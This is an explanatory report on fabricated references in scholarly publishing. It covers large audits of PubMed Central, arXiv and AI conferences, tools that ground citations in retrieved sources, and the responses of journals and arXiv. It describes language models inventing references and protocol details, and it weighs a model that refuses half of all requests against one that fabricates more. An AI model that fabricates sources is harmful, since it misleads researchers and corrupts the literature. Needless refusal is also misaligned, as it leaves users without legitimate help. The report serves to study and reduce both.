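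Rates of fabricated references are highest in social science and computer science, where researchers also use language models heavily. In PubMed Central, the rate is clearly higher in the least influential tenth of journals and clearly lower in the most influential tenth. Among the journals in between, it ranges from 0.11% to 0.24% with no steady trend, so their reputation is a poor guide to the reliability of their reference lists.

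False references are more common in papers with one author or a small team than in papers with large teams. Papers with false references also tend to have less experienced authors. Zhao and colleagues counted how many papers each last author, who in many fields is the senior one, had published up to 2022. Last authors on arXiv papers with false references had published 62.1% fewer papers than last authors on comparable papers. In PubMed Central, the difference was 27.4%.

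By 2025, these authors were publishing about as much as the comparison group. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models let inexperienced or careless researchers produce more papers. This may be true, but early-career researchers usually publish more each year anyway, so these authors would probably have partly caught up without AI.

False references give credit to people who did not earn it. They favor researchers who already publish a lot, and they name men 6.4 percentage points more often than comparable real references do. Zhao and colleagues found that the genuine references in the affected papers also lean towards prominent researchers, which fits the preference for famous papers that models show in experiments. The bias in genuine references may matter more than the false references, since models probably suggest many more real papers than invented ones, though Zhao and colleagues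 call the evidence on this point only suggestive.

### Confirmed cases in biomedicine

Topaz began the *Lancet* audit after a mistake of his own. He told 林 that he had used an AI tool to polish a commentary and had checked every reference, but missed a false one the tool had added. The journal's editor caught it.

The audit covers 2,471,758 open-access papers that appeared in PubMed Central between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. These papers contain 125.6 million references. Topaz and colleagues checked only the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, a number that leads to one record in the PubMed database. Their software fetched each record and compared it with the reference. Filters and a language model then removed mismatches caused by garbled entries or harmless variations, such as shortened titles. The software searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and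 Google Scholar.

Suppose a paper cites a nonexistent article by Varga and Holm with a number that belongs to an eye study. The software would detect the mismatch, fail to find the title and count the reference as fabricated. If the paper instead cited Lindqvist's real article with the wrong number, the software would find the title and record an ordinary error.

Three reviewers independently checked 500 entries and found that when the software labeled a reference as fabricated, it was right 91% of the time. If that rate holds for the final list, about 3,700 of the 4,046 references on it are fabricated and about 360 are false alarms, or roughly one false alarm for every 270,000 references checked. However, the reviewers agreed only moderately, and the test did not measure how many fabrications the software missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organization that produces medical reviews, told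 Retraction Watch that the letter leaves out considerable details of its methods.

The 4,046 fabricated references appeared in 2,810 papers. News reports often confuse the share of papers affected with the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which is higher because some papers contain several.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
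|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 (3.5 per 10,000) | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 (21.8 per 10,000) | 51.3 in the last quarter |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 (36.1 per 10,000) | 56.9 |

The share of papers affected rose about tenfold, while the number of fabricated references rose more than twelvefold. By early 2026, affected papers contained an average of 1.6 fabricated references, up from just over one in 2023. In one of the worst examples, a 2025 paper on a technique in urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the software could check were fabricated.

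Review articles, which summarize earlier research, had a 57% higher rate than other papers, at 16.7 compared with 10.6 per 10,000. These are probably rates of papers containing false references, although CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) calls them fabrication rates and 林's article presents them as numbers of false references. The whole audit found 11.4 affected papers per 10,000, which is the average of the two rates if about one paper in eight is a review. It also found 16.4 false references per 10,000 papers, but the two rates could average 16.4 only if nearly every paper were a review.

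Topaz told 林 that the rate is higher for reviews because they have longer reference lists and their authors are more likely to use AI to sort through the literature. The longer lists alone might explain the difference. If reviews cite about 57% more works than other papers, each of their references is no more likely to be false. False references in reviews may still do more harm, because doctors rely on reviews when they write treatment guidelines.

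### Why the biomedical figures differ

Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central in a single month, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues confirmed in three years. The gap is smaller when similar periods are compared, because most of the confirmed cases are recent. The *Lancet* audit covered an average of about 66,000 papers a month, so its rate for late 2025 comes to about 340 fabrications a month, still only about one twenty-fourth of Zhao and colleagues' estimate. The size of the collections doesn't explain the gap, since Zhao and colleagues' sample implies slightly fewer papers per month.

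The main reason is almost certainly that Topaz and colleagues excluded the 28.5 million references without a PubMed identifier. Most of these lead to websites, books and reports, but most fabricated references should be among them too. A nonexistent article has no PubMed record, so a reference to it should have no identifier. The audit could catch a fabricated reference only if it carried another article's identifier.

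A reader's comment under Retraction Watch's article suggests how that happens. Few journals ask authors for PubMed identifiers, so publishers or PubMed Central probably add them with software that looks for the closest record. If the software accepts poor matches, it attaches a real article's number to a false reference. In that case, the audit mainly found fabrications that resembled PubMed records.

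The same reader searched reference lists for works credited to both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", common placeholder names, and reported more than 300 suspicious articles. One of them, a 2025 article in a materials science journal, had at least nine references that appeared to be fabricated, all with dead DOIs. Neither PubMed nor PubMed Central covers that journal. Nobody has published an audit of materials science on the scale of the biomedical ones.

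The teams also define fabrication differently. If a model heavily rewords the title of a real article, Zhao and colleagues' method counts the reference as part of the excess, while Topaz and colleagues try to filter it out as an error. Topaz and colleagues' 4,046 is therefore best treated as a count of mostly confirmed cases, and Zhao and colleagues' 8,140 as an estimate of the total. The estimate is probably much closer to the scale of the problem in biomedicine.

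### Computer science conferences

Conference papers in computer science are easier to audit because they mostly cite work that a few good databases cover. Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. They found at least one false reference in 20 papers (0.28%) from 2024 and 275 (2.59%) from 2025. At EMNLP, the last of the three conferences in 2025, the figure was 3.7%. Most of the affected papers there were in the conference's main selections, whereas about half of those from earlier in the year were in workshops.

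These figures are probably too low. Sakai and colleagues checked only references that mentioned arXiv or one of the language conferences, and they stopped checking a paper once they found one false reference. But they also counted a reference as false if they found a similar paper and at least two main details were wrong, so their definition includes some corrupted references.

In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) called a citation mysterious if the cited title did not exist at the location given in the reference. At four supercomputing conferences, they found none in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. Their software flagged every reference without an exact match, usually five to ten per paper, and they checked these by hand. Some of the 38 were real papers with reworded titles. In one paper, more than half of the references had reworded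 titles or could not be traced.

Xu and colleagues covered 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security.

| Audit | Conferences | Earlier share of papers affected | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | AI and computer security | 0.89% (2020–2024) | 1.61% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language processing | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% |
| Bienz and colleagues | Supercomputing | 0% (2021) | 3.7% |

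Xu and colleagues' earlier figure is the highest of the three, and it hardly changed between 2020 and 2024. Their definition depends only on the title, so it includes real papers whose titles people garbled or copied wrongly, as with the citation button on OpenReview. If such mistakes continued at the old rate, they would account for more than half of the affected papers in 2025. The other two audits left out most of these mistakes, so the increase looks much steeper in their results.

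GPTZero found 100 false references at NeurIPS 2025, and Ansari later classified them. The finding confirms that the problem reaches the most selective conferences, but the count can't be compared directly with these rates because GPTZero used its own software and definition.

Little has been published about papers that appeared after February 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* reports that the number of false references at the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a computing education conference, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when they affected 2.3% of papers. Badalova and Mayr report that the organizers of ACL 2026 found citations of nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers during their final checks. Sakai and colleagues found 32 affected papers in the main selections of ACL 2025. The organizers may have checked more thoroughly than Sakai and colleagues did, so the real increase could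 be smaller, but there is no sign of a decline at either conference. Researchers probably wrote many of these papers with models from 2025, so any benefit from newer models may take a while to appear in print.

### Nature's estimate for all fields

Naddaf and Quill tried to estimate how many publications across all of science contain fabricated references. With the company Grounded AI, they took a random sample of just over 4,000 articles, book chapters and conference papers from 2025, with equal numbers from five large publishers. Grounded AI's software ranked them by how suspicious their references looked, and *Nature*'s journalists checked the top 100 by hand. Of these, 65 contained at least one reference to a publication that did not seem to exist. In another 22, the suspicious references were genuine. The remaining 13 were unclear, often because the reference was to a regional journal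 in another language.

If 65 in 4,000 is typical of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025, more than 110,000 of them contain an invalid reference. Chance alone could have made the 65 about 16 higher or lower, which gives a range of roughly 86,000 to 142,000. Small publishers might do worse than the five large ones, and the software flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked. Both suggest the true figure is higher. But Naddaf and Quill did not run the same test on publications from before 2023, so their figure includes any errors people would have made without language models.

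Their rate of 1.6% is about seven times the *Lancet* audit's 2025 rate of one paper in 458. This is further evidence that requiring a PubMed identifier excluded most of the fabrications, though the samples also differ in subject. The estimate of 110,000 counts publications, so it isn't directly comparable with Zhao and colleagues' 146,932 references.

### Other possible causes

None of these audits can prove that a language model wrote a particular reference. Topaz and colleagues name two other possible reasons for the rise, which are paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality papers to researchers who need publications) and a change in which journals PubMed Central includes. If the archive had recently added many careless journals, the rate would have risen without any change in authors' habits.

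The *Lancet* audit found signs of paper mills. Two people were core authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, on subjects as different as gene editing, vaccines and gut bacteria. Those papers contained only 15 of the 4,046 fabricated references. Topaz also told Retraction Watch that the cases are concentrated among large open-access publishers, where others have found paper mills active. But paper mills can use language models too, so evidence of a paper mill doesn't rule out that a language model fabricated the references.

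Bienz and colleagues describe a case that may have been deliberate. One nonexistent article turned up on ResearchGate, a website where researchers share papers, as an unfinished text with bulleted lists and empty figures. Someone had uploaded it on the submission deadline for the conference where the paper citing it appeared. The same account has since posted 40 similar texts.

Indexing changes can't explain the rise at computer science conferences, because Sakai, Bienz and their colleagues each compared the same conferences over time. Copying explains some cases, but someone or something had to invent each false reference before it could be copied.

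Zhao and colleagues have the best evidence that models are the main cause. They estimated AI use from the wording of arXiv abstracts and found that fields with more of it had more false references, with a correlation of 0.44. Individual papers with more estimated AI use also had more false references. Authors seldom admit to using AI for references. All four supercomputing conferences required authors to disclose AI use, but no paper mentioned using it for this purpose. One paper that acknowledged using AI only for grammar contained a web link with a tag that ChatGPT adds.

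The timing is harder to explain. Both large audits found the steepest rise from mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues point out that biomedical papers usually appear 100 to 200 days after submission. But ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so this delay alone would have put the rise in 2023. Gradual adoption could explain the additional year. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came when AI tools began to search the web and collect references automatically. This doesn't fit well with the evidence that models invent fewer references when they can search, but it could still be right if the new tools led many more people to get their references from AI.

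### Trivial and essential references

Hosseini considers nonexistent papers a smaller problem than inaccurate or biased citations, and calls the *Lancet* analysis "simplistic" because it counts every fabricated reference equally. If a paper cites Varga and Holm only for the remark that children enjoy growing crystals, its findings don't depend on the reference, but a review that averages their crystal sizes with those from real studies includes false data in its result. Hosseini and David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, argue that using a fabricated reference as a source of data amounts to data fabrication.

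The objection is fair about harm, though it doesn't change the count. Topaz, who partly agrees, told Retraction Watch that in many of the papers with one or two false references, which make up 91% of those affected, the errors are probably honest mistakes by authors who didn't check what an AI tool gave them. But the number of false references in a paper is only a rough guide to the damage, because a single one can support the main conclusion. Someone would have to read the sentence around each of the 4,046 references to see what depends on it. That would be far less work than finding them, but nobody has published such an analysis.

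## What reduces fabrication while the text is being written?

Finding false references in published papers takes a lot of checking, so it's better to keep them out of the first draft. Developers have tried having models write from retrieved papers or databases, copy bibliographic records instead of generating them, and tie each step of a protocol to a source. Users can also ask a question several times or tell the model to leave out anything uncertain. These methods work much better against nonexistent papers than against unsupported claims or invented procedures.

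### Writing from retrieved papers

OpenScholar is a free system that answers questions about the scientific literature using 45 million open-access papers. Asai, He and colleagues' *OpenScholar* (2024) described the method, and *Nature* published a later version of the study in February 2026. The system works in five steps.

1. A search program compares the question with about 234 million passages of 250 words each and fetches the 100 closest. It adds results from Semantic Scholar and a web search.
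2. A second program reads each passage together with the question and scores its relevance, with extra weight for much-cited papers. It usually keeps the best ten passages, and no more than three from any one paper.
3. The model drafts an answer and marks its claims with the numbers of the passages.
4. The model writes up to three suggestions for improving the draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises.
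5. The model looks for claims that need a citation but don't have one, and adds one from the retrieved passages.

When GPT-4o was asked for sources without retrieval, 78.7% of the papers it cited in computer science and 94.8% in biomedicine did not exist. The fairest comparison for OpenScholar is Llama 3.1 8B, which Asai and colleagues trained further to make OpenScholar's own model. Without retrieval, Llama's rates were 92.1% and 97.6%. OpenScholar's were both zero, largely because it is designed to cite passages it has already retrieved.

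Those passages may still not support the claims. To measure this, Asai and colleagues combined citation precision and recall into one score, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. A system with 60% precision and 40% recall, for example, has an F1 of 48%. OpenScholar scored 47.9% on computer science questions with its own model and 39.5% with GPT-4o. The researchers also removed one step at a time to see how much each contributed.

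| Version | F1 with OpenScholar's model | F1 with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 47.9% | 39.5% |
| Without relevance scoring (step 2) | 28.2% | 22.9% |
| Without feedback (step 4) | 50.2% | 31.0% |
| Without the citation check (step 5) | 44.0% | 30.6% |

Choosing the right passages helped most. The citation check helped less, and it carries the risk that a model will write a sentence from memory and then attach the closest passage.

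The scores are probably somewhat too low, because a sentence fails if its source is cited only in the sentence next to it. Asai and colleagues describe OpenScholar's citation accuracy as on par with human experts', so the experts' answers may not score highly either.

According to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), 16 scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers to those of human experts 51% of the time, or 70% when GPT-4o wrote OpenScholar's answers. They preferred answers from GPT-4o alone to the experts' 32% of the time. These preferences are weak evidence about citations, because only 9% of the 59 explanations that Asai and colleagues analyzed mentioned citations, while 29% mentioned how much the answer covered.

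OpenScholar's test questions were about research findings, not laboratory methods, and its design doesn't suit long protocols. At first the model receives at most about 750 words of any one paper. That may cover only part of a 90-step procedure, and the model could fill in the missing steps from memory. Adding more passages isn't a simple solution. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B more passages without the extra training, its citation score fell to as low as 10%. Onweller and colleagues saw a similar decline when research agents searched more.

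### Looking up recipes in a database

LLaMP, the system that Chiang and colleagues compared with GPT-3.5 on the battery recipe, gets its information from the Materials Project, a free database of calculated properties of materials, along with recipes from published papers. A supervising model (normally GPT-4) splits the question among assistants, each of which can query one section of the database. If a query fails, the assistant reads the error message and tries again. For a recipe, the database supplies the conditions and the DOI of their source paper.

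Only two examples support the claim that this improves recipes. LLaMP's recipe for yttrium manganese oxide contains no lithium, unlike GPT-3.5's, and gives more specific heating steps: 250 °C for two hours, then 700–930 °C for 10 to 18 hours in air. But it gives no quantities. It also calls the method a solid-state reaction, which normally means heating mixed powders, although the first step dissolves the ingredients in water.

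The confusion may have started in the database. Chiang and colleagues call its recipes "expert-curated" in one place, but in their list of tools they write that software extracted the recipes from papers. Such software can assign a temperature to the wrong step or merge two experiments into one, and the faulty recipe still has a real DOI. LLaMP may also have garbled a correct record while summarizing it. Either way, a user would have to read the cited paper to discover the error.

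Even correct data can lead to an unsupported answer. In one example, a user asked for the stiffest compound of silicon and oxygen with the lowest formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). LLaMP found five candidates with low formation energies and then looked up their stiffness, but the database returned figures for other crystal forms of silicon dioxide. LLaMP flagged the mismatch, then picked the stiffest of these other forms and described its formation energy as probably low, without looking it up. The stiffness figure was real, but the database results didn't support the conclusion.

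The benefit also depends on the model. Chiang and colleagues tested LLaMP on the bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of ten metals. With GPT-4, LLaMP's answers differed from the database by an average of 14.6 gigapascals (GPa). With the small model Llama 3, the average difference was 47.4 GPa, slightly more than GPT-4's 41.2 GPa without the database. Giving GPT-4 a general web search instead of the database left its error almost unchanged, at 41.7 GPa.

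### Copying references instead of writing them

Models with web search often find the right paper and then write its reference from memory, according to Rao and Callison-Burch. They built a small tool, clibib, to avoid this. It sends a DOI or other identifier to a service run by the reference manager Zotero, which collects records from Crossref, PubMed and other catalogues. The service returns the publisher's details for the paper without involving a language model. Rao and colleagues' link checker, urlhealth, also uses ordinary code to do the checking.

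Rao and Callison-Burch tried clibib on the 931 papers in their test, which come from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. In the one-stage version, the model had to find the paper's DOI or web address, call clibib and write the reference. In the two-stage version, the model first wrote a reference using web search, then separate code fetched the record for the model to use in revising it.

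| Model | Fields correct without clibib | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | Not tested | 94.9% |

With two stages, the share of references with every field correct rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% in the one-stage version.

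Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that it's better to separate searching from revising. They may be right, but the comparison unfairly favors the two-stage version. Its code took each paper's web address, DOI or title from the test set, so it nearly always started from the right paper. A researcher whose chatbot has supplied a wrong DOI doesn't have this advantage, so 92.5% is a best case.

The answer key also came partly from the same Zotero service, which could have inflated the gains. To check, the researchers measured the gains separately in the three fields where they had compared records with an independent database. Those gains were slightly larger, which suggests that the shared source did not inflate the results.

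Copying works best when a reference has only small errors. Of the 1,372 references with an error, 65% had only one or two wrong fields, and the two-stage version fully corrected 58% of those. Another 14 references clearly contained the details of a different paper, and it fully corrected only two of them. The largest improvements were in issue numbers, where errors do little harm, and in DOIs and page numbers. A correct DOI makes every later check easier.

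The test doesn't show what clibib does with fabricated references, because all 931 papers in it exist. If the lookup finds nothing, the model's original entry stays, and a user could easily mistake it for a checked one. In the one-stage version, 11% of lookups found nothing, rising to 15% for recent papers.

If the user has already found a paper, it's simpler to export its record directly than to have the model write the reference. Rao and Callison-Burch expect exported records to be almost perfectly accurate for papers with a DOI. Exporting fixes corrupted references but not unsupported citations, which may become more convincing once every detail is correct.

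### A source for every step

*BioMARS 2.0* applies a similar idea to protocols. The system searches for papers and technical documents, chooses one main source for the method, and extracts its operations, materials, recipes, timing and troubleshooting advice. Each extracted operation or time comes with a quotation, and a program checks that the quotation appears in the source. A model then puts the steps in order and writes them out, linking each step to its source sentences.

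The final check uses fixed rules instead of a language model. It looks for missing, repeated or reordered steps and for numbers that have changed between the plan and the finished text. If the chatbot in the alum example had worked this way, the check should have flagged a change from 0.1 °C to 1 °C per hour between the plan and the text.

The researchers compared the new system with FlashRAG, a toolkit for ordinary retrieval, on 47 tasks using four models. Depending on the model, average scores were 74 to 82 out of 100 with FlashRAG and 87 to 95 with the new system, and most of the gain came from more accurate content. For instance, in a protocol for growing retinal tissue from mouse cells, the new system specified 5% oxygen for the first ten days and 20% after that, while the FlashRAG version left out the oxygen level.

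These scores mainly measure how faithfully a protocol follows its source. Software helped produce the grades, which experts then confirmed, and nobody ran the 376 protocols as part of the comparison. A protocol that copied a misprint could therefore score well. The rules also can't detect an unsuitable source or a genuine quotation that the model misinterpreted.

Errors can also enter later, when a model turns the protocol into commands for a robot. *BioMARS 2.0* reports a case in which DeepSeek V4 Flash named the wrong growth medium in a command, although the steps were otherwise correct. The system requires a person to approve each protocol before laboratory use.

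*PRISM* tests a protocol in a virtual copy of the laboratory rather than checking it against the literature. One model gathers procedures from the web and another turns them into a plan. A third criticizes the plan and a fourth corrects it, for up to three rounds. Another model translates the plan into robot commands, which the system runs in the simulation. If the simulation shows a problem, such as a robot arm reaching too far or a plate going into a closed machine, that last model revises the commands.

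The team ran its DNA-copying test procedure on real robots but tested its other procedure, a method of staining cells for imaging, only by computer. It graded protocols for the DNA-copying procedure against one that GPT-5 wrote and a biologist validated, so other models could lose points for a different approach that would have worked.

The two systems detect different faults. A procedure that cools alum ten times too fast will pass in a robot simulation, because the movements are possible. A check against the source would catch that error, but it would miss an instruction to put a plate into a closed machine if the source contained the same instruction. Step checkers such as BioPRM could help with protocols that have no source. For claims about completed experiments, the evidence has to come from logs, as in ScientistOne.

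### Asking several times

A user who doubts an answer can ask again and see whether it changes. Chiang and colleagues propose a way to measure this for numerical answers:

consistency = e^(−s/√n) × n/N

Here N is the number of attempts, n is the number that gave a usable answer, and s is the standard deviation of those answers. A model that gives the same number every time scores 1, while one that gives widely scattered numbers, or rarely answers, scores close to 0.

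In the bulk modulus test, with five attempts per metal, GPT-4 and LLaMP had similar reliability scores (0.910 and 0.900), but GPT-4's average error was 41.2 GPa and LLaMP's was 14.6 GPa.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly exposes guesses that vary, but not a mistake that the model has learned. All the answers come from the same weights, so their agreement isn't evidence that they are true. If training has left a model with a 95% probability of giving one particular wrong number, five attempts will all give that number 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

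The bulk modulus "errors" are distances from values in the Materials Project, the database LLaMP reads, so they are a less clear example than they seem. Those values are calculated, and for some metals they are far from measured ones. LLaMP gives 296 GPa for iron, but the measured value is about 170 GPa, which is also GPT-3.5's answer. Some of GPT-4's "errors" may therefore be correct measured values.

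Formation energies are a better example. Darwin, a language model trained on scientific text, scored 0.997 for consistency, but its average error was 2.2 electronvolts (eV). That is larger than many of the energies themselves, and far too large to be explained by the difference between calculation and measurement. LLaMP was slightly less consistent, at 0.953, but its average error was 0.009 eV.

The consistency score also understates some inconsistency. LLaMP's average s/√n in the bulk modulus test was 2.7 GPa, which on its own would give a score of 0.07. Its actual score, averaged over ten metals, was 0.900. These figures are consistent with LLaMP giving identical answers for nine metals and widely varying answers for the tenth. The score also depends on the unit. In megapascals, the number for the same spread would be a thousand times larger, and any metal with slightly varying answers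 would score almost 0.

Repetition is more useful for references, because invented titles tend to vary, as Naser's test showed. But a model that always cites the same famous paper for a claim will look dependable even if the paper doesn't make that claim.

### Leaving questions unanswered

A model that answers "I don't know" fabricates nothing, but it doesn't help the researcher either. Chiang and colleagues' results show both effects. They asked several systems for the band gaps (the energy an electron needs to start carrying current) of ten uncommon materials, five times each. LLaMP's answers for these materials ranged from about 0.7 to 3.7 eV.

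| System | Attempts with a usable answer | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | – |
| Gemini Pro | 60% | 0.96 eV |
| GPT-4 with web search | 66% | 0.58 eV |
| Llama 3 | 86% | 1.09 eV |
| Darwin | 100% | 1.95 eV |
| LLaMP | 95% | 0.18 eV |

GPT-4 had answered every question about ten common semiconductors, so it seems to have declined other questions when it didn't know the answer. Darwin answered every question and made the largest errors. LLaMP, which used the database, answered nearly all the questions with values close to the database's, so looking up the answer was better than guessing or declining.

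GPT-4 gave a formation energy in only 18% of attempts, and even with this caution, its answers were off by an average of 1.7 eV.

Instructions alone don't seem to be enough either. Naser told ten models to cite only papers they were confident existed, and most still invented a large share of their references. Training can have a stronger effect, as the theory about rewards for guessing predicts, but it may make a model decline to answer too often.

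Topaz and colleagues' 2026 test of missing references gives some idea of how many real references are lost when a model refuses more often. For every 100 requests, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 52, fabricated 10 references and named at most 38 real papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever refused, fabricated 13 references and named at least 77 real papers. Opus 4.8 therefore gave three fewer false references but about 39 fewer real ones. It would be the better choice only if a false reference did more than about 13 times as much harm as a real one does good.

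This calculation counts any real paper as useful, even if it doesn't support the claim, so it probably overstates Sonnet 4.5's performance. The two models also differ in more than their willingness to refuse. Comparing one model with and without training to abstain would properly measure the downside of abstaining.

An answer that leaves out a single detail is much more useful than a refusal of the whole request. In Rao and Callison-Burch's one-stage version, clibib filled in 49% of the fields that models had left blank but corrected only 18% of those they had made up. A blank also shows the reader what is missing. When a source says only to change the medium every other day, *BioMARS 2.0* leaves the volume empty in the robot command, so a scientist has to supply it.

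### A checking routine for researchers

None of these tools removes the need to check a reference or procedure before relying on it. The routine below starts with the quickest checks. Someone short of time should apply the whole routine to the sources and quantities that the result depends on.

1. **Open the DOI.** Confirm that it leads to the paper in the reference. If it doesn't, search for the title in Crossref or PubMed, since Google Scholar lists some papers that don't exist.
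2. **Compare every field with the publisher's record.** Replacing the whole entry with an exported record is safer than correcting it by hand. Author, venue and year are the best fields to start with, because Rao and Callison-Burch found that an entry with all three right is unlikely to describe a different paper.
3. **Find the passage.** Look in the full text, not just the abstract, for the sentence or table that supports the claim.
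4. **Match each quantity.** Check the number, the unit, and the material or equipment it applies to. Then read the source's steps in order to see whether the model has left any out.
5. **Recompute the amounts.** For a reaction, count the atoms on each side, which exposes the extra lithium in GPT-3.5's battery recipe. For a dilution, multiply the strength of the stock by the volume added and divide by the total volume. The retinal medium in *BioMARS 2.0*, for example, includes 5.1 ml of a stock at 100 times working strength, in a total of about 523 ml. The result is 0.97 times working strength, close enough to the intended 1.
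6. **Ask a specialist to review the protocol before anyone uses it.** The specialist should look for missing controls, unsuitable conditions and dangers that the text doesn't mention. Another language model isn't an adequate substitute, since *PRISM* cites a safety test in which leading models missed critical laboratory hazards more than 30% of the time.

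## What do journals, conferences and preprint servers do about it?

Several publishers and conferences now use software to screen reference lists before publication, and some reject papers or ban authors over false references. In the largest studies, most false references still got through, but the papers studied predate many of the current rules.

### Screening at submission

Reviewers rarely look up cited papers, so the best time to check that references exist is before a manuscript reaches them. Frontiers, an open-access publisher, says that about 5% of manuscripts show potential reference problems. Some of these are false alarms, so someone has to check each flagged manuscript. Naddaf and Quill estimated that 1.6% of publications from 2025 cite a work that doesn't exist. If the same were true of manuscripts sent to Frontiers, and its software caught them all, about a third of flagged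 manuscripts would cite a nonexistent work. The real proportion may be higher, because the estimate covers only published work and journals presumably reject some of the worst manuscripts.

Taylor & Francis, another large publisher, told Retraction Watch that it sends a manuscript back to its authors if it has doubtful references. It usually rejects the manuscript if these make up more than a small share of the references or seriously undermine the paper. Authors who get a manuscript back can fix honest mistakes, but they can also replace a nonexistent paper with a real one they haven't read. The real paper may not support the claim it is cited for, and checking that references exist can't detect this.

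In May 2026, the open-access publisher PLOS was still exploring ways to screen references across all its journals. The *Science* journals already use automated checks, and a spokesperson said they had not found a false reference in any paper they had published, according to *谁的锅？* (roughly, "Whose fault is it?"; 李 and 梅, 2026). How encouraging this is depends on how thoroughly the journals have searched their older papers.

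Rates of fabricated references seem to differ a great deal between publishers. In the *Lancet* audit, Topaz's team found that one publisher's rate was more than 14 times that of the most selective journals. Better screening might explain part of the gap, but Topaz told Retraction Watch that raw comparisons would be misleading because publishers have different numbers and types of papers in PubMed.

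### What moderators and reviewers miss

arXiv's moderators are volunteer experts who decide whether a submission is suitable, without giving it a full peer review. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, they estimate, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But 78.8% of all nonexistent citations still passed moderation.

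The two results are consistent because arXiv accepts most of what it receives. If both figures apply to the same period, the rejected manuscripts contained only about 6% of all submitted references, so even at 4.5 times the usual rate they contained about a fifth of the false ones. Moderators also weren't checking reference lists systematically, so they probably removed most of these false references by rejecting papers for other faults.

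Peer review doesn't seem to catch many fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Journals may do somewhat better than this suggests. Some of the unmatched references may be real works that the databases lack, which a journal has no reason to remove, and the sample leaves out preprints that journals rejected, perhaps because of their references. But authors may have dropped some false references while revising for other reasons, so peer review may not account for all the removals.

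### Corrections and retractions

When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers, according to 林. That leaves about 45 with a correction, a retraction or some other notice. Part of the delay is understandable, because most of the papers had come out since the start of 2025 and many publishers probably didn't know about the false references.

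Outcomes vary even when a publisher knows about a fabrication. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, retracted a commentary about the aging brain on 6 July 2026, a little over nine months after publishing it. 李 and 梅, citing the retraction notice, report that the authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed identifiers into formatted references and hadn't checked the result. The commentary had more than ten references, most of which matched nothing in public databases. The authors had also made a figure with AI, which broke the journal's rules.

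If the identifiers were correct, the authors started with real papers and Copilot replaced them with nonexistent ones. Exporting the catalogue records would have prevented this.

In the second case, the two editors and the deputy editor of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial about attacks on academic freedom in their own journal in May 2026. By September, Taylor & Francis was investigating it for fake references and citation errors, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026). The publisher asked the editors for details that would verify the references, but their answers did not address its concerns. It retracted the editorial on 12 November, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026). The editors could not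 explain how the errors got there, so a language model is only one possible source.

The third article appeared in Springer Nature's *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* in November 2025 and criticized PubPeer as open to misuse. PubPeer users soon flagged five references that don't appear to exist. The article also credits a cofounder of Retraction Watch with a nonexistent article in *Nature*. A year later, the journal had not updated it, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

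Another Springer Nature journal acted faster, retracting a paper on fertility in Hong Kong in December 2025, two months after publishing it. 李 and 梅 report that the corresponding author had asked for the retraction. These few cases made the news, so they may not be typical. But they suggest that what happens to a paper depends partly on how its authors and publisher respond, as well as on how many of its references are false.

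### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv makes every author responsible for the whole of a paper, including any incorrect references, whatever tool produced them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the one-year ban in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page, as Tay points out. In the wording that 404 Media quotes, a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must then accept any later paper before the author can post it on arXiv.

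Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. Only some will need to have their next papers accepted elsewhere first. This requirement typically ends after three papers.

The ban can apply to all of a paper's authors if they agreed to be listed. For a physics collaboration with thousands of members, arXiv would instead rely on the collaboration to identify and discipline whoever posted the paper without clearance, and arXiv might also suspend that person.

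arXiv hasn't announced a minimum number of false references. The test is whether the evidence is "incontrovertible", so one leftover message from a chatbot could count for more than several doubtful references. A single reference that nobody can find may be hard to use as proof, because people also garble titles and copy false references from other papers.

Finding the offenders is difficult too. arXiv uses a detection algorithm and accepts complaints from readers. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that plenty of detection tools exist, but they take a lot of work to test and install and soon go out of date. Times Higher Education summed up the reaction of research integrity experts in its headline, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

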